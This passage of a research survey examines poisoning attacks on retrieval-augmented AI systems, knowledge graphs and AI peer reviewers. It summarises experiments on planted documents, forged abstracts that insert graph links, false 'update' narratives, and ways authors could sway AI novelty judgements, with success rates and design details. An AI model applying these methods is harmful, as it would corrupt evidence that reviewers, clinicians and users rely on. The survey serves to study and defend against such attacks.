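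These documents, however, used prompt injection to make the model show a link, output a command or refuse to answer. The experiment shows that a hundred documents can be retrieved for a wide range of queries. Because the documents contained no arguments, it does not show that they could make a model accept a false claim for all of those queries. The finding about retrieval probably does apply to the scientific literature. Manuscripts in one subfield lead to similar queries, so a single planted survey article could turn up in the reviews of many of them.

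### Documents that look ordinary

A planted document is only useful to an attacker while it stays in the corpus, and moderators or readers may remove one that looks wrong. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes a method meant to make planted text read naturally. The method starts from a genuine passage on the topic and changes some words, keeping the passage close to the query and limiting its perplexity. A language model then adds a sentence that makes the false claim in the passage's own style.

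Ten annotators with experience in language-processing research rated 600 passages. Based on their combined ratings, 22 of Qian's 150 passages (14.7%) counted as suspicious, compared with 85 of the 150 made by Zou and colleagues' method (56.7%) and 11 of the 150 genuine ones (7.3%). The difference between Qian's passages and the genuine ones could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064), though a larger study might well confirm it.

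The annotators judged how plausible the passages looked and did not check whether the claims were true. The passages were only about a hundred tokens long. A whole forged paper gives a reader more chances to notice a mistake, but it also lets an attacker surround one false claim with pages of sound material.

Qian's attack, with one document per question, succeeded on 57.5% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, according to a GPT-4 judge. Qian reran Zou and colleagues' method under the same rules and got 48.2%, nearly the same as the 48% they had found with one planted document in five. Some of these successes may not be real, because the judge also counted 21.3% of answers as successes in a control test where Qian's documents were tuned for retrieval but contained no false claim. When Zou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested documents built only to be retrieved, success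 never exceeded 10%. Qian's comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Corpus size and choice of retriever

A bigger corpus contains more genuine documents that match the query well, so a planted document needs a higher similarity to rank in the top k, but this threshold rises slowly. If the similarities between a query and the documents in the corpus follow a normal curve, the tenth-best of 100,000 documents lies about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the tenth-best of 21 million about 4.9. Making the corpus 210 times larger therefore raises the threshold by only 1.2 standard deviations.

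Qian measured the effect on Natural Questions by adding Wikipedia passages to the corpus. The last column divides the attack success rate by the retrieval rate. This ratio only roughly estimates how often the attack succeeded once a planted document was retrieved, because the retrieval rate counts the top ten documents and the model normally received five.

| Corpus size | Planted document in top ten | Attack success | Success per retrieval |
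|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% | 69% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% | 66% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% | 59% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% | 56% |

The attack's success rate fell faster than the rate at which the planted document was retrieved. Qian suggests that genuine documents dilute the planted one's influence even when the search returns it. A large corpus may therefore do more to keep a planted document from changing the answer than to keep it from ranking highly.

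Zou and colleagues saw no such decline when they moved their attack from corpora of a few million texts to a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million. Success stayed between 94 and 100%. They planted five documents per question, and these resembled the questions so closely that they still took nearly all the places in the search results. Corpus size seems to matter mainly when an attacker plants few documents and disguises them.

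The choice of retriever similarly matters more when an attack is tuned to one. Zou and colleagues' attack was not, and its success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 95 to 97% across three retrievers. Zhang and colleagues' single documents, also not tuned to a particular retriever, succeeded 89 to 97% of the time with the same three. Qian tuned documents to one retriever, Contriever, and tested them on five others. The rate at which they reached the top ten fell from 84.6% to an average of 64.7%, with a low of 57.2% for a commercial model from Cohere. Average attack success fell from 57.5% to 39.3%. Keeping the retriever secret would therefore weaken a tuned attack but would do little against a document that just resembles the query.

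Some AI reviewers combine keyword and embedding search, then rerank the results with a small model. When Qian also tested these extra steps, retrieval in the top ten fell to 67.3% and attack success to 41.5%. When Qian tuned the documents to pass these steps as well, the figures rose slightly, to 71.6% and 44.1%. These steps rank documents only by relevance, unlike filters and voting schemes designed to counter poisoning.

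### What decides belief when sources conflict

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, studied only how models use documents given to them, not how the documents are retrieved. They used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health, for which experts had labelled real web documents as helpful or harmful. They added false documents written by a language model. The table shows how often two models reached the correct conclusion after reading a single document.

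| Document | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, from the web | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| False, written from scratch by a model | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

On its own, GPT-4.1 answered most of the general health questions correctly, but it almost always switched to a wrong answer after reading one well-written false document. It still answered 60.7% correctly when the document was existing misinformation that a language model had only reworded. Amirshahi and colleagues think documents written from scratch do more damage because they don't have the awkward phrasing of real misinformation.

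A model's training also affected which false claims it believed. All the models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than false claims about topics such as duct tape as a treatment for warts. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers put more effort into countering COVID-19 misinformation because it got so much public attention. Qian noticed similar resistance to false claims about well-established constants such as the speed of light, and this resistance accounted for about 18% of that attack's failures.

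These single-document results are a worst case, because a real search would usually return some sound evidence too. Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 mixtures of helpful and false documents, and found that it could stay accurate. When they paired one helpful document with one false one, their order made almost no difference.

Larger amounts of sound evidence also seem to weaken simple attacks, but they help much less when the planted document already dismisses that evidence. Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve 50 documents per question, five of them planted, so only about a tenth of what the model read was false. The attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger version of this idea, in which the system reads additional correct material. It cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' method, with one planted document, from 69%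 to 14%. The success rate of Zhang and colleagues' own document, which calls the correct answer outdated, fell only from 97% to 80%.

### When the truth takes more work than the lie

The helpful health documents had the advantage of addressing the question directly, which good evidence often doesn't do. *DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark for research agents, which search repeatedly and decide when they have found enough. It tests what happens when only the false document addresses the question directly.

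None of the true documents in the study's 100 tasks states the answer. For example, one task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records. A second, independent set of records leads to the same answer. The researchers ran each task with the true documents alone, then again after adding one short, ordinary-looking article that gives a wrong answer, such as the wrong supplier, but contains no instructions to the model.

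Adding the article to the corpus reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In most of the new errors, the agent gave the article's answer. GPT-5.4 did so on 80.4% of the tasks it had solved without the article. The agents had already shown that they could find the right answer, and every record they needed was still available. They are also much newer than the models in the other experiments, so general progress had not removed the weakness.

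The agents that accepted the false answer had searched less and seen fewer of the records. Some gave the false answer even after a search returned records that refuted it. Telling the agents to verify their findings reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

*DRNOISE* separates these two failures with a formula. Let r be the chance that the agent finds a refutation before it stops searching. Let δ₀ be the chance that it gives the false answer without having found one, and δ₁ the chance that it does so anyway after finding one. The overall chance of the false answer is

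d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

A competent agent can still fail often if the false answer takes one step to find and the true one takes several. Suppose that an agent never gives the false answer once it has the refutation (δ₁ = 0) and always gives it otherwise (δ₀ = 1). The refutation takes three searches to assemble, and before each search the agent has a 20% chance of stopping because it already has an answer. It then completes all three with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, and gives the false answer 49% of the time. If the refutation takes five searches, it gives the false answer 67% of the time.

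Repeated searching helps in some cases. Zou and colleagues also attacked an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, and their attacks succeeded 52 to 72% of the time, compared with over 90% for the simple system. The agent writes its own queries, which probably match the planted documents less closely than the original question does. The agent's design also affects how much performance drops. GPT-5.4 lost 66 points on *DRNOISE* in the standard research framework but 48 in a different one.

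Judging novelty is more like *DRNOISE* than the health questions. Hardly any papers state that a particular idea is new or untried, so a reviewer has to infer this from many papers that each cover part of the topic. A planted paper can directly state that its authors introduced the method two years ago, or that no earlier work has attempted it.

### Why retrieval is easier for an attacking author

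None of these experiments involved scoring a scientific paper, so their relevance to AI reviewers has to be inferred. The attacks all depend on knowing roughly what somebody will ask. This is hard with a public chatbot, because the attacker has to guess which questions users will type and how they will phrase them. An author who wants to influence the review of their own manuscript has much less to guess, because the AI reviewer draws its queries from the manuscript, and the author chose the title, terminology and description of the problem.

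The author still doesn't know the exact wording of the queries, but Zou and colleagues' results suggest that this matters only a little. After planting their documents, they had GPT-4 reword the questions, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

An AI reviewer also gives a planted document several chances. If each query has a probability p of retrieving it, and the queries are independent, then the probability that at least one of n queries does so is

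1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The model that King and Worthington tested ran about 12 searches per review. If each search independently had a 10% chance of returning the planted document, the chance that at least one of the 12 would return it would be 72%. Queries about the same manuscript overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 10%.

Manuscripts also often introduce new terms, and a query that contains a new term has few good matches in the literature. A document then needs only a low similarity to the query to rank in the top k, however large the corpus is. This would help a planted document that uses the same term.

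Some features of AI reviewers make planted documents harder for an author to use. Jiang and Ng's system first receives only titles, authors and abstracts, so a planted paper has to look useful from its abstract. The three-month cutoff in *AppliedScientist* requires an attacker to plan ahead, which an author can do because they know about the manuscript before anyone else. Someone who wants to harm a rival's paper can usually start only when the rival posts a preprint.

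### Why a score is harder to change

In the question-answering experiments, the retrieved documents were the only evidence in the model's input, and one false statement could determine the answer. An AI reviewer also reads the manuscript, which may be thousands of words long, and the score it gives depends on clarity, soundness and experiments as well as on prior work. A planted paper may not affect most of these.

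The expected effect on a score is roughly a product of four factors:

expected shift = P(retrieved) × P(believed, if retrieved) × change in the rating × weight of the rating

Jiang and Ng's reviewer combines several ratings into one score. As an invented example, suppose that the search in a reviewer like this returns the planted paper for 70% of manuscripts, and that the model accepts the paper's claim in half of those cases and lowers the originality rating by two points. If originality has a weight of 0.2, each affected manuscript loses 0.4 points, but the average loss over all manuscripts is only 0.14. An attack that succeeds in about a third of cases could therefore produce a shift that is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between reviews.

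The written review may be easier to influence than the score because it contains factual judgements, such as whether an earlier paper already used the same method, that resemble the questions in the experiments. Zou and colleagues tested one such task, in which the model decides whether retrieved texts support or refute a claim, and the attack succeeded for 97% of claims. A human editor who reads that a method already exists might reject the paper even if the AI score has barely changed.

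The model's knowledge will also probably protect it less when it evaluates papers than it did against false claims about COVID-19. A new manuscript often builds on work from the last year or two, some of it published after the model's training data ends, so the model has no firm knowledge with which to contradict a planted paper about that work. The claim that made Zhang and colleagues' documents so effective, that newer results have replaced older ones, is also normal in a scientific paper.

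The manuscript's own wording may also bias the model. Amirshahi and colleagues varied how users phrased their health questions. When the phrasing assumed the wrong answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions without any documents fell from 88.9% to 66.7%. Adding one helpful document raised it to 93.0%. Manuscripts are nearly always written as if their work is original, so an AI reviewer may be biased toward agreeing, and the retrieved papers are the main evidence that could correct this.

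An attacker who wants to lower a rival's score might need only one planted paper that claims to have done the work first, though that paper has to outweigh the manuscript's own claim to be new. Authors who want to raise their own score benefit from the manuscript's framing, but they need to stop the real earlier work from counting against them. They can try to push that work out of the top k retrieved papers, which takes about as many planted papers as the AI reviewer reads, or they can plant one paper that gives the reviewer a reason to disregard it.

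## Forged abstracts in knowledge graphs built from papers

In the attacks described so far, the model reads the planted document. Some research software instead uses a knowledge graph that another program has already compiled from the literature. A forged paper can then affect an answer even if no person or model reads it after the graph is built.

AI reviewers use graphs in several ways. *GraphMind* (2025), a tool for judging novelty, takes papers from arXiv and Semantic Scholar and connects a manuscript to highly cited works and works with similar content. *GraphReview* (2026) gathers evidence from a graph while it evaluates a paper. One prompt in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, makes a model turn the manuscript into a graph of its stronger and weaker claims. This graph is built only from the manuscript, so planted papers can't affect it.

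Knowledge graphs help reviewers by combining facts from many papers. If one paper reports that a drug blocks a protein and another that the protein drives a disease, software can follow the two links and suggest the drug as a treatment, even if neither paper mentions it. In medicine, a graph can also be used to check what a model writes, as Alber and colleagues did. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, object that these graphs are built from the same literature, so an attack that corrupts enough papers could also corrupt the check.

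The best evidence on forged papers comes from *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), in which Yang, Xu and colleagues built and attacked a graph of drugs and diseases. No published AI reviewer seems to consult such a graph.

### From sentences to links

The graph covers 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes, and its links come from the abstracts of 3,818,528 papers in Medline, a database of medical literature. Software first marks the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each abstract. A parser then works out the grammar of each sentence and finds the shortest chain of words connecting two names. In "aspirin reduces the risk of stroke", the chain is "reduces – risk – of". A lookup table then turns the chain into a type of relation, such as "treatment". Other researchers made the table by grouping such chains and labelling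 the groups by hand.

If sentences give different relations for the same pair, the graph records the most frequent one. This rule determines only the type of link. If no paper has connected a drug and a disease before, a single sentence determines their relation, and no step checks whether the study behind it was sound.

Yang and colleagues tested how easily a false sentence can add a link to a knowledge graph. They took 2,000 unlinked drug–disease pairs, picked a real abstract for each, and swapped in the names of the drug and the disease. At least 30% of the pairs became linked when they tried four extraction methods, one of them specialised in biomedicine. At least 20% still became linked after they randomly replaced 60% of the words, which left text that no editor would accept.

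### How the graph ranks drugs

To find candidate treatments for a disease, a second program gives every drug, disease and relation an embedding. In DistMult, the simplest of the three ranking methods that Yang and colleagues used, the score for drug u, relation r and disease v is

score(u, r, v) = u₁r₁v₁ + u₂r₂v₂ + … + uₙrₙvₙ

Training adjusts the numbers until links in the graph score higher than absent links. The program then scores every drug for the disease and ranks them.

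A two-dimensional example shows how one added link can change a ranking. Let the treatment relation be (1, 0.5) and the disease (2, 2), so that a drug's score is 2u₁ + u₂. Drug A at (3, 1) scores 7, drug B at (2, 2) scores 6, and drug C at (1, 1) scores 3. If somebody then adds a treatment link between C and the disease, training has to raise C's score, and the quickest way is to move C in the direction (2, 1). One such step takes C to (3, 2), where it scores 8 and ranks first, even though A and B have not changed. In a real graph, C's other links would limit how far it moves, so a drug with few links should be easier to move.

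Yang and colleagues first added single links to the graph without writing any text. Before the attack, 1.9% of the promoted drugs ranked in the top ten for the target disease and 0.3% ranked first. After one added link, 64.3% ranked in the top ten and 48.2% ranked first. ConvE, one of the other two ranking methods, was less sensitive. Its links share most of their parameters, so adding one changes less.

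Promoting a drug for all diseases at once took more links. For this test, the researchers ranked drugs with PageRank, a formula that rates a node by the links pointing to it. Rankings kept improving until about ten links, though a few drugs reached the top ten with four.

### How one abstract adds a link

An outsider usually can't edit a knowledge graph but may be able to publish a paper. Yang and colleagues therefore built Scorpius, which writes an abstract that makes the extraction software add a chosen link to the graph.

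Scorpius first chooses which link to add. It collects nodes near the drug and near the disease and considers the links between them that the graph does not yet contain. For each one, it estimates how much the link would raise the drug's rank and how plausible the ranking model already rates it. It picks the link with the best combination of the two, because a filter could easily remove an effective but implausible link.

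The link the attacker chooses does not have to connect the drug to the disease. In the paper's example, the attacker wants to promote pregabalin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, as a treatment for pterygium, a growth on the surface of the eye. The forged link connects pregabalin to elastin, a protein. The forged abstract describes hardened arteries in mice, so a search for suspicious papers about the eye disease would not find it.

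Scorpius then finds a real sentence that expresses the right kind of relation, replaces the names, and has ChatGPT expand it into an abstract. BioBART, a smaller model trained on biomedical text, rewrites the abstract to make it harder to recognise as ChatGPT's work while preserving the wording that the extraction software needs. The rewritten abstracts promoted drugs more effectively than ChatGPT's unedited ones at every level of filtering.

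To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues mixed each forged abstract into the 3,818,528 real ones, rebuilt the graph and ranked the drugs again. They tested 400 drug–disease pairs, matching each of the 80 drugs mentioned most often in Medline with five random diseases. For 71.3% of the pairs, adding one forged abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

The 71.3% is higher than the 64.3% for links added directly, which is odd because Yang and colleagues treat direct insertion as the upper limit for forged text. The two figures probably have different denominators. The 71.3% seems to cover only drugs that already ranked in the top 1,000, which had fewer places to rise.

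### Conditions that helped or hindered the forger

Rare drugs and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones. The researchers simulated new drugs by deleting all of a drug's existing links. The main experiment used the most common drugs, so it may understate the risk for the drugs that new manuscripts tend to discuss.

Larger graphs with more types of node resisted forged abstracts better. Yang and colleagues varied the graph's size from 20,000 to 60,000 nodes, then enlarged it to 120,000 with material from another medical graph. Even in the largest version, forged abstracts had a strong effect when the filter was lenient.

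A graph built from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, was more vulnerable to forged abstracts than a Medline graph with the same number of nodes. This held at every level of filtering when the attack promoted a drug for one disease. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. However, the Medline graph drew on millions of papers and the bioRxiv graph on one year of preprints, so the Medline graph may have had more links per node, which would also make a single new link matter less. The result is still a reason for caution about small graphs built from recent preprints.

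The default defence was a filter that removes implausible links. Forged abstracts clearly raised rankings when the filter was set to low or medium, and raised them much less when it was set to high. But the high setting also removed many true links and made the rankings worse. A genuine discovery can look as implausible as a forgery, so a strict filter may delete the links that matter for judging new work.

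Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge the text of the abstracts, and at a strict setting it let 78.2% of the forgeries through. Human readers too found the forgeries hard to tell from abstracts written by people.

The language models in this experiment date from 2023 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. Current models would write more convincing abstracts, but they might also be better at detecting them. A language model that extracts relations could use more context than a table of word chains does. The source text also matters. *MEDAKA* (2025) describes a medical graph that language models extracted from drug leaflets released by a medicines regulator. An outsider would find it much harder to add a leaflet to that collection than to post a preprint on bioRxiv.

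### Why ordinary planted text does worse in a graph

The closest newer evidence comes from graph-based RAG, in which a language model reads the corpus in advance, builds a graph of its entities and relations, and writes a short description of each. To answer a question, the system searches the graph and gives the model the descriptions it finds, often with some of the original text.

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Zou and colleagues' attack, which plants the question together with a false answer, on ordinary RAG and on two systems that use knowledge graphs. The attack succeeded on 69.5% of medical questions with ordinary RAG, 58.9% with Microsoft's GraphRAG and 56.8% with LightRAG, a lighter alternative. These figures may include some of the systems' ordinary mistakes, since any wrong answer counted as a success.

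Liang and colleagues give several reasons for the drop. The search compares the question with the descriptions in the graph, so copying the question into a planted document no longer helps if the extraction step rewords it. The extracting model may also leave out the false claim, or choose the true one when it processes both together. GraphRAG also gives priority to relations between entities with many links. A well-known treatment has hundreds of links, while one a forger has just introduced may have only one.

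Their own attack works around these obstacles. It replaces a relation that several questions depend on, adds supporting entities to give the false relation more links, and presents the change as an update. With GPT-4o writing the planted text, this raised success on the medical questions to 75.8%. When success required one particular wrong answer, the rate was 73.8%. The supporting entities mattered most. Going from none to three raised success by 40 to 60 percentage points.

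Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate on the medical set by only 2.9 points, and letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by 5.8 points. Labeling each source's trustworthiness helped more. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7% when questionable texts were labeled 3 out of 5 and clean ones 5 out of 5. However, the experimenters knew which texts they had forged, and an operator would have to guess.

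### False claims presented as later findings

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of an update by starting from a fact already in the graph and inventing a series of events that leads to the false claim, with dates and a plausible background. The extraction step then connects the false claim to well-established entities, and the answering model tends to treat the latest event as the current state of knowledge.

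The table shows how often four attacks made a system give the planted answer to medical questions. GraphRAG and LightRAG each have a local search for individual entities and relations, and a global search for broader themes.

| System | Question plus false answer | True answer called outdated | Replaced relation | Invented later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 72.2% | 72.0% | 69.9% | 71.2% |
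| GraphRAG, local | 15.2% | 34.2% | 28.7% | 63.2% |
| GraphRAG, global | 10.4% | 19.6% | 12.6% | 43.3% |
| LightRAG, local | 14.8% | 50.3% | 29.7% | 57.4% |
| LightRAG, global | 13.4% | 33.2% | 21.9% | 42.5% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 20.8% | 22.5% | 21.3% | 39.9% |

All four attacks work about equally well against ordinary RAG. Against graphs, the invented history clearly works best, but less well than it does against ordinary RAG. Graph indexing therefore gives partial protection. How much is uncertain, because Liang and colleagues, using different medical questions, measured a much smaller drop for the first attack and much higher success for their own.

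The choice of answering model made little difference. With LightRAG's local search, Chen and colleagues' attack on medical questions succeeded between 56.9% and 60.0% of the time for versions of Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Llama. Two of the three defences they tried look for instructions or override them, and the third rewords the question. None lowered success on the medical questions by more than half a percentage point. This is unsurprising because the planted text contains no instructions and keeps its meaning however the question is worded. The attack also needs little text, since success stopped rising at about 120 words, which is shorter than many abstracts.

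A pre-registered test with a 2026 model from DeepSeek found lower success rates. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, attacked a LightRAG system that answers questions about British building rules. Five planted passages per question succeeded for 33 of 150 questions when they targeted the text and for 22 when they targeted relations in the graph, as Liang and colleagues' attack does. He had predicted that targeting relations would succeed more often. The criterion for success was strict: the answer had to contain the false value and omit the true one.

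Answers repeated invented updates more often. He forged three notices of amendments to the rules, and all 18 answers gave the false value as current. Most also included the original value but called it superseded, so none of them counted as successes under the strict criterion, even though a reader would still have applied the wrong rule.

He also found that removing a document from the search results does not necessarily remove its content. In one test, a filter withheld the text of a genuine amendment because it was not on an approved list. For 14 of 16 questions, the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph's descriptions, because these do not record which document they came from. If a graph of scientific papers works the same way, a forged claim could stay in the graph after the paper that introduced it was removed, until somebody rebuilt the graph.

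An attacker who can edit existing text may not need to add new text. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, rewrote a few passages of *The Little Prince* and made a GraphRAG system give chosen false answers to 93.1% of targeted questions about the book. In another test, they changed 60 of 134,072 words, mainly to obscure which names the pronouns referred to, and accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. Authors can revise only their own preprints in this way. Each test also used 20 to 30 questions and a graph built from a single document, so no other source could supply the correct facts.

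### What a corrupted ranking means for a review

An AI reviewer might consult a graph to see whether a manuscript's claim that a drug treats a disease is plausible. It could look for a direct link between the two, as Alber and colleagues' check did, or look up how highly the drug ranks. The pregabalin forgery would change the ranking but not the result of the direct lookup, because it adds no link between the drug and the disease. However, the name-swapping test shows that a forger can often create the direct link too.

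A rough calculation shows how quickly forgeries make a ranking less informative. Assume that 40% of true treatments rank in the top ten, which is an invented figure. In the clean graph, 1.9% of the tested drugs did so for random diseases. A top-ten rank is then about 21 times as likely for a true treatment as for a random pair. If a fraction s of the false claims come with an added link that works as well as those Yang and colleagues inserted directly, the ratio becomes

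ratio = 0.40 / [(1 − s) × 0.019 + s × 0.643]

If s is 5%, the ratio falls to about 8. If the reviewer knows that such a link is behind the claim, the ratio is about 0.6, so the high rank no longer supports the claim. In practice, the ratio would start below 21 because authors' mistaken claims are usually more plausible than random pairs.

Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, tested whether AI models trust false data in a knowledge graph. They gave nine models a tool for querying a graph of software code that contained false security claims. The models accepted the false claim in all 269 valid trials when asked about it directly, and in 3 to 55% of cases when the prompt was open-ended. One model, GPT-5.1, rejected the false data when it appeared in the prompt but accepted it every time it came from the tool. A request to review a paper is open-ended, but a system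 that queries the graph about each claim separately would be closer to the direct questions. The researchers put the false claims in the graph themselves, so they didn't test how easily a forged paper could get into a graph.

Even if a reviewer treated the graph as accurate, its score for the manuscript might not change much. A drug's rank only predicts what may be worth testing, and a good review should give more weight to the manuscript's own trial or experiment. The effect would probably be larger for a paper that only proposes a treatment based on earlier literature, because the graph covers most of that paper's evidence.

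The same forged link makes a manuscript's claim look better supported but can also make it look less new, so whether it helps or harms the manuscript depends on what the reviewer wants to know. An honest author could cause the same problem by accident. If the manuscript is online as a preprint and the graph includes preprints, the link that seems to confirm or anticipate the claim may come from the manuscript itself. A reviewer can rule this out only if the graph records which papers each link came from.

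## How retrieved papers change a judgement of novelty

A paper is new only in relation to earlier work, so a judgement of novelty depends on retrieval more directly than any other part of a review. If the search returns different papers, the verdict on the same manuscript can change. An attacker could manipulate the search to make a rival's work look old or their own look new. How likely this is to succeed depends on how the system uses the retrieved papers to reach a verdict.

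### From claims to a verdict

Most novelty checkers follow similar steps. A language model extracts the manuscript's main claims and turns them into search queries. A search service returns candidate papers, a ranking step picks the closest few, and a model compares these with the manuscript and judges its novelty.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) used a short version of this procedure in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. A model extracts up to three contributions from an abstract and writes five queries a reviewer might use to probe them. The system keeps the most relevant paper for each query, so the judging model reads five abstracts. Shahid and colleagues' checker passes on ten papers, and its reranker favours papers that match the idea in every facet (purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application) over those that match it in only some.

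That checker also has an explicit rule for the verdict. An idea is novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one facet. For retrieved papers b₁ to bₖ, this means

novel = (differs from b₁) and (differs from b₂) and … and (differs from bₖ)

An idea counts as "not novel" if a single retrieved paper matches it in every facet. If the search misses that paper, the idea counts as novel, because the rule applies only to retrieved papers.

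Other systems also lean towards "novel" when they find nothing. The AI Scientist, an automated research system with its own novelty check, treats an idea as novel if its search ends without a decision. In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance when they checked reviewers' statements about novelty against the literature. Finding no close match counted as support for a statement that a paper was new, while a statement that it was not new needed a specific earlier paper.

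### The effect of retrieval without an attack

Sternlicht and colleagues tested how much retrieval improves these judgements. They selected 154 highly rated ICLR 2026 papers that most reviewers had praised as original and none had called unoriginal, and 145 rejected papers that most reviewers had called unoriginal and none had praised as original. Language models then judged each paper's abstract with and without the five retrieved abstracts. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the "novel" and "not novel" verdicts and is 100 when every verdict is correct.

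Retrieval raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 70.7 to 76.4 and that of GPT-5.4 from 66.6 to 72.6. The scores of three other models rose or fell by less than three points. The wording of the instructions could matter far more. In a test where models picked the more novel of two ideas, GPT-5.4's score fell by 52.6 points when the instructions no longer said that reviewers had found exactly one of the two novel.

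More elaborate searching did not help much either. Shahid and colleagues' checker, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 56 on the human-written papers, while the same model scored 78 with a single plain prompt and no retrieval. The checker did much better on the novel papers than on the unoriginal ones (71 versus 41), as one would expect from a rule that calls an idea novel unless the search finds a match.

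Poisoned retrieval could do damage even where retrieval improves accuracy only slightly, because an attacker only needs it to affect the verdict. A small average gain can also hide many changes that cancel out. Sternlicht and colleagues tested the models on a second set, which combined the 154 original papers with 154 ideas written by a language model. On this set, retrieval turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts into wrong ones. The published scores imply that it also corrected 25 wrong verdicts, so 47 of 308 verdicts changed for a net gain of three. Some of these changes are probably random variation between runs.

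### Correct verdicts that retrieval overturned

Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten of the 22 cases to see how retrieval caused errors. They chose cases that GPT-5.4 judged correctly in all three runs without retrieval and incorrectly in all three runs with it.

Five were original papers that GPT-5.4 now called unoriginal. One of these described how a visual error by one AI agent can grow as other agents build on it. Without retrieval, the model judged the problem and its proposed solution substantially original. After the search returned a 2024 paper on errors that snowball within a single model, it judged that the main idea had been anticipated. Another paper combined two known mathematical tools for comparing distributions. Without retrieval, the model had identified both tools and still counted their combination as original. Given an earlier paper on each tool, it called the work a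 direct combination of existing ingredients.

The other five were AI-written ideas that the model had rightly rejected. One proposed learning representations of taste and smell from images, language, audio and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first dismissed this as a broad mixture of known components. It then read five related papers, found that none covered the whole idea, and called it novel. Sternlicht and colleagues think their instructions contributed to the error by defining novelty relative to the papers provided.

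All the retrieved papers in these cases were genuine, but an attacker could exploit the same weaknesses. A false precedent might only need to match part of a rival's paper to make the rest look minor. Someone promoting a weak paper might benefit from a list of related papers that all differ from it, even when the model would have recognised the idea as old without them. These ten cases came from one model and were chosen because retrieval had done harm, so they can't show how often either would happen.

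### A novelty score that ignored the search

Some systems run a search that hardly affects the score. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) tests eight automated systems against the novelty scores that ICLR reviewers gave in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers rated technical and empirical novelty separately. For each rating, Liu and Zhai chose 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring papers on which reviewers closely agreed.

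RAG-Novelty retrieves ten papers similar to the manuscript and has a language model rate the manuscript from 1 to 10. Its ratings correlated with the reviewers' scores at 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty. The other seven systems had correlations between −0.20 and 0.18.

Liu and Zhai then rescored every paper using the retrieval summary for another paper chosen at random. The correlations stayed at 0.68 and 0.58, although they should have fallen if the search had informed the ratings.

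The summary contained only two numbers, the average similarity and average date of the retrieved papers. The swap therefore shows only that these two averages had little influence. The cases from Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that a model would not ignore abstracts it can read.

RAG-Novelty seems to have been rating general quality. Its scores separated accepted papers from rejected ones, and their correlation with reviewers' novelty scores disappeared when only accepted papers were considered. A system like this would be hard to manipulate through planted documents, but only because it makes little use of prior work. Good agreement with human novelty scores is therefore poor evidence that a system checks the literature or that poisoning the literature would affect it.

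### When the search finds too little

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, describe a system whose score depends entirely on what it retrieves. It divides an idea into pieces, such as the problem, the reasoning steps and the proposed method. For each piece v, it finds the most similar prior work and records the similarity s(v). It then combines the pieces, with a larger weight w(v) for those that connect many others:

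novelty = 1 − Σ w(v) s(v) / Σ w(v)

If the search finds nothing similar, s(v) is low and the novelty score is high, whether the prior work doesn't exist or the search missed it.

One test idea proposed handling conflicting sources in question answering by "probabilistic opinion pooling", a technique statisticians have long used under the name "linear opinion pooling". The search did not connect the two terms. The closest paper it found on the method was a 2015 paper about a different way of combining beliefs, with a similarity of 0.635. Eight of the idea's 13 pieces were reasoning steps, and most of those also had low similarities. The system gave the idea 9.79 out of 10, while experts had given it 5.67. Six language models that rated the idea directly all came closer, with scores between 6 and 8. For another idea, the search found the relevant literature, and the system's score of 5.53 almost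 matched the experts' 5.50.

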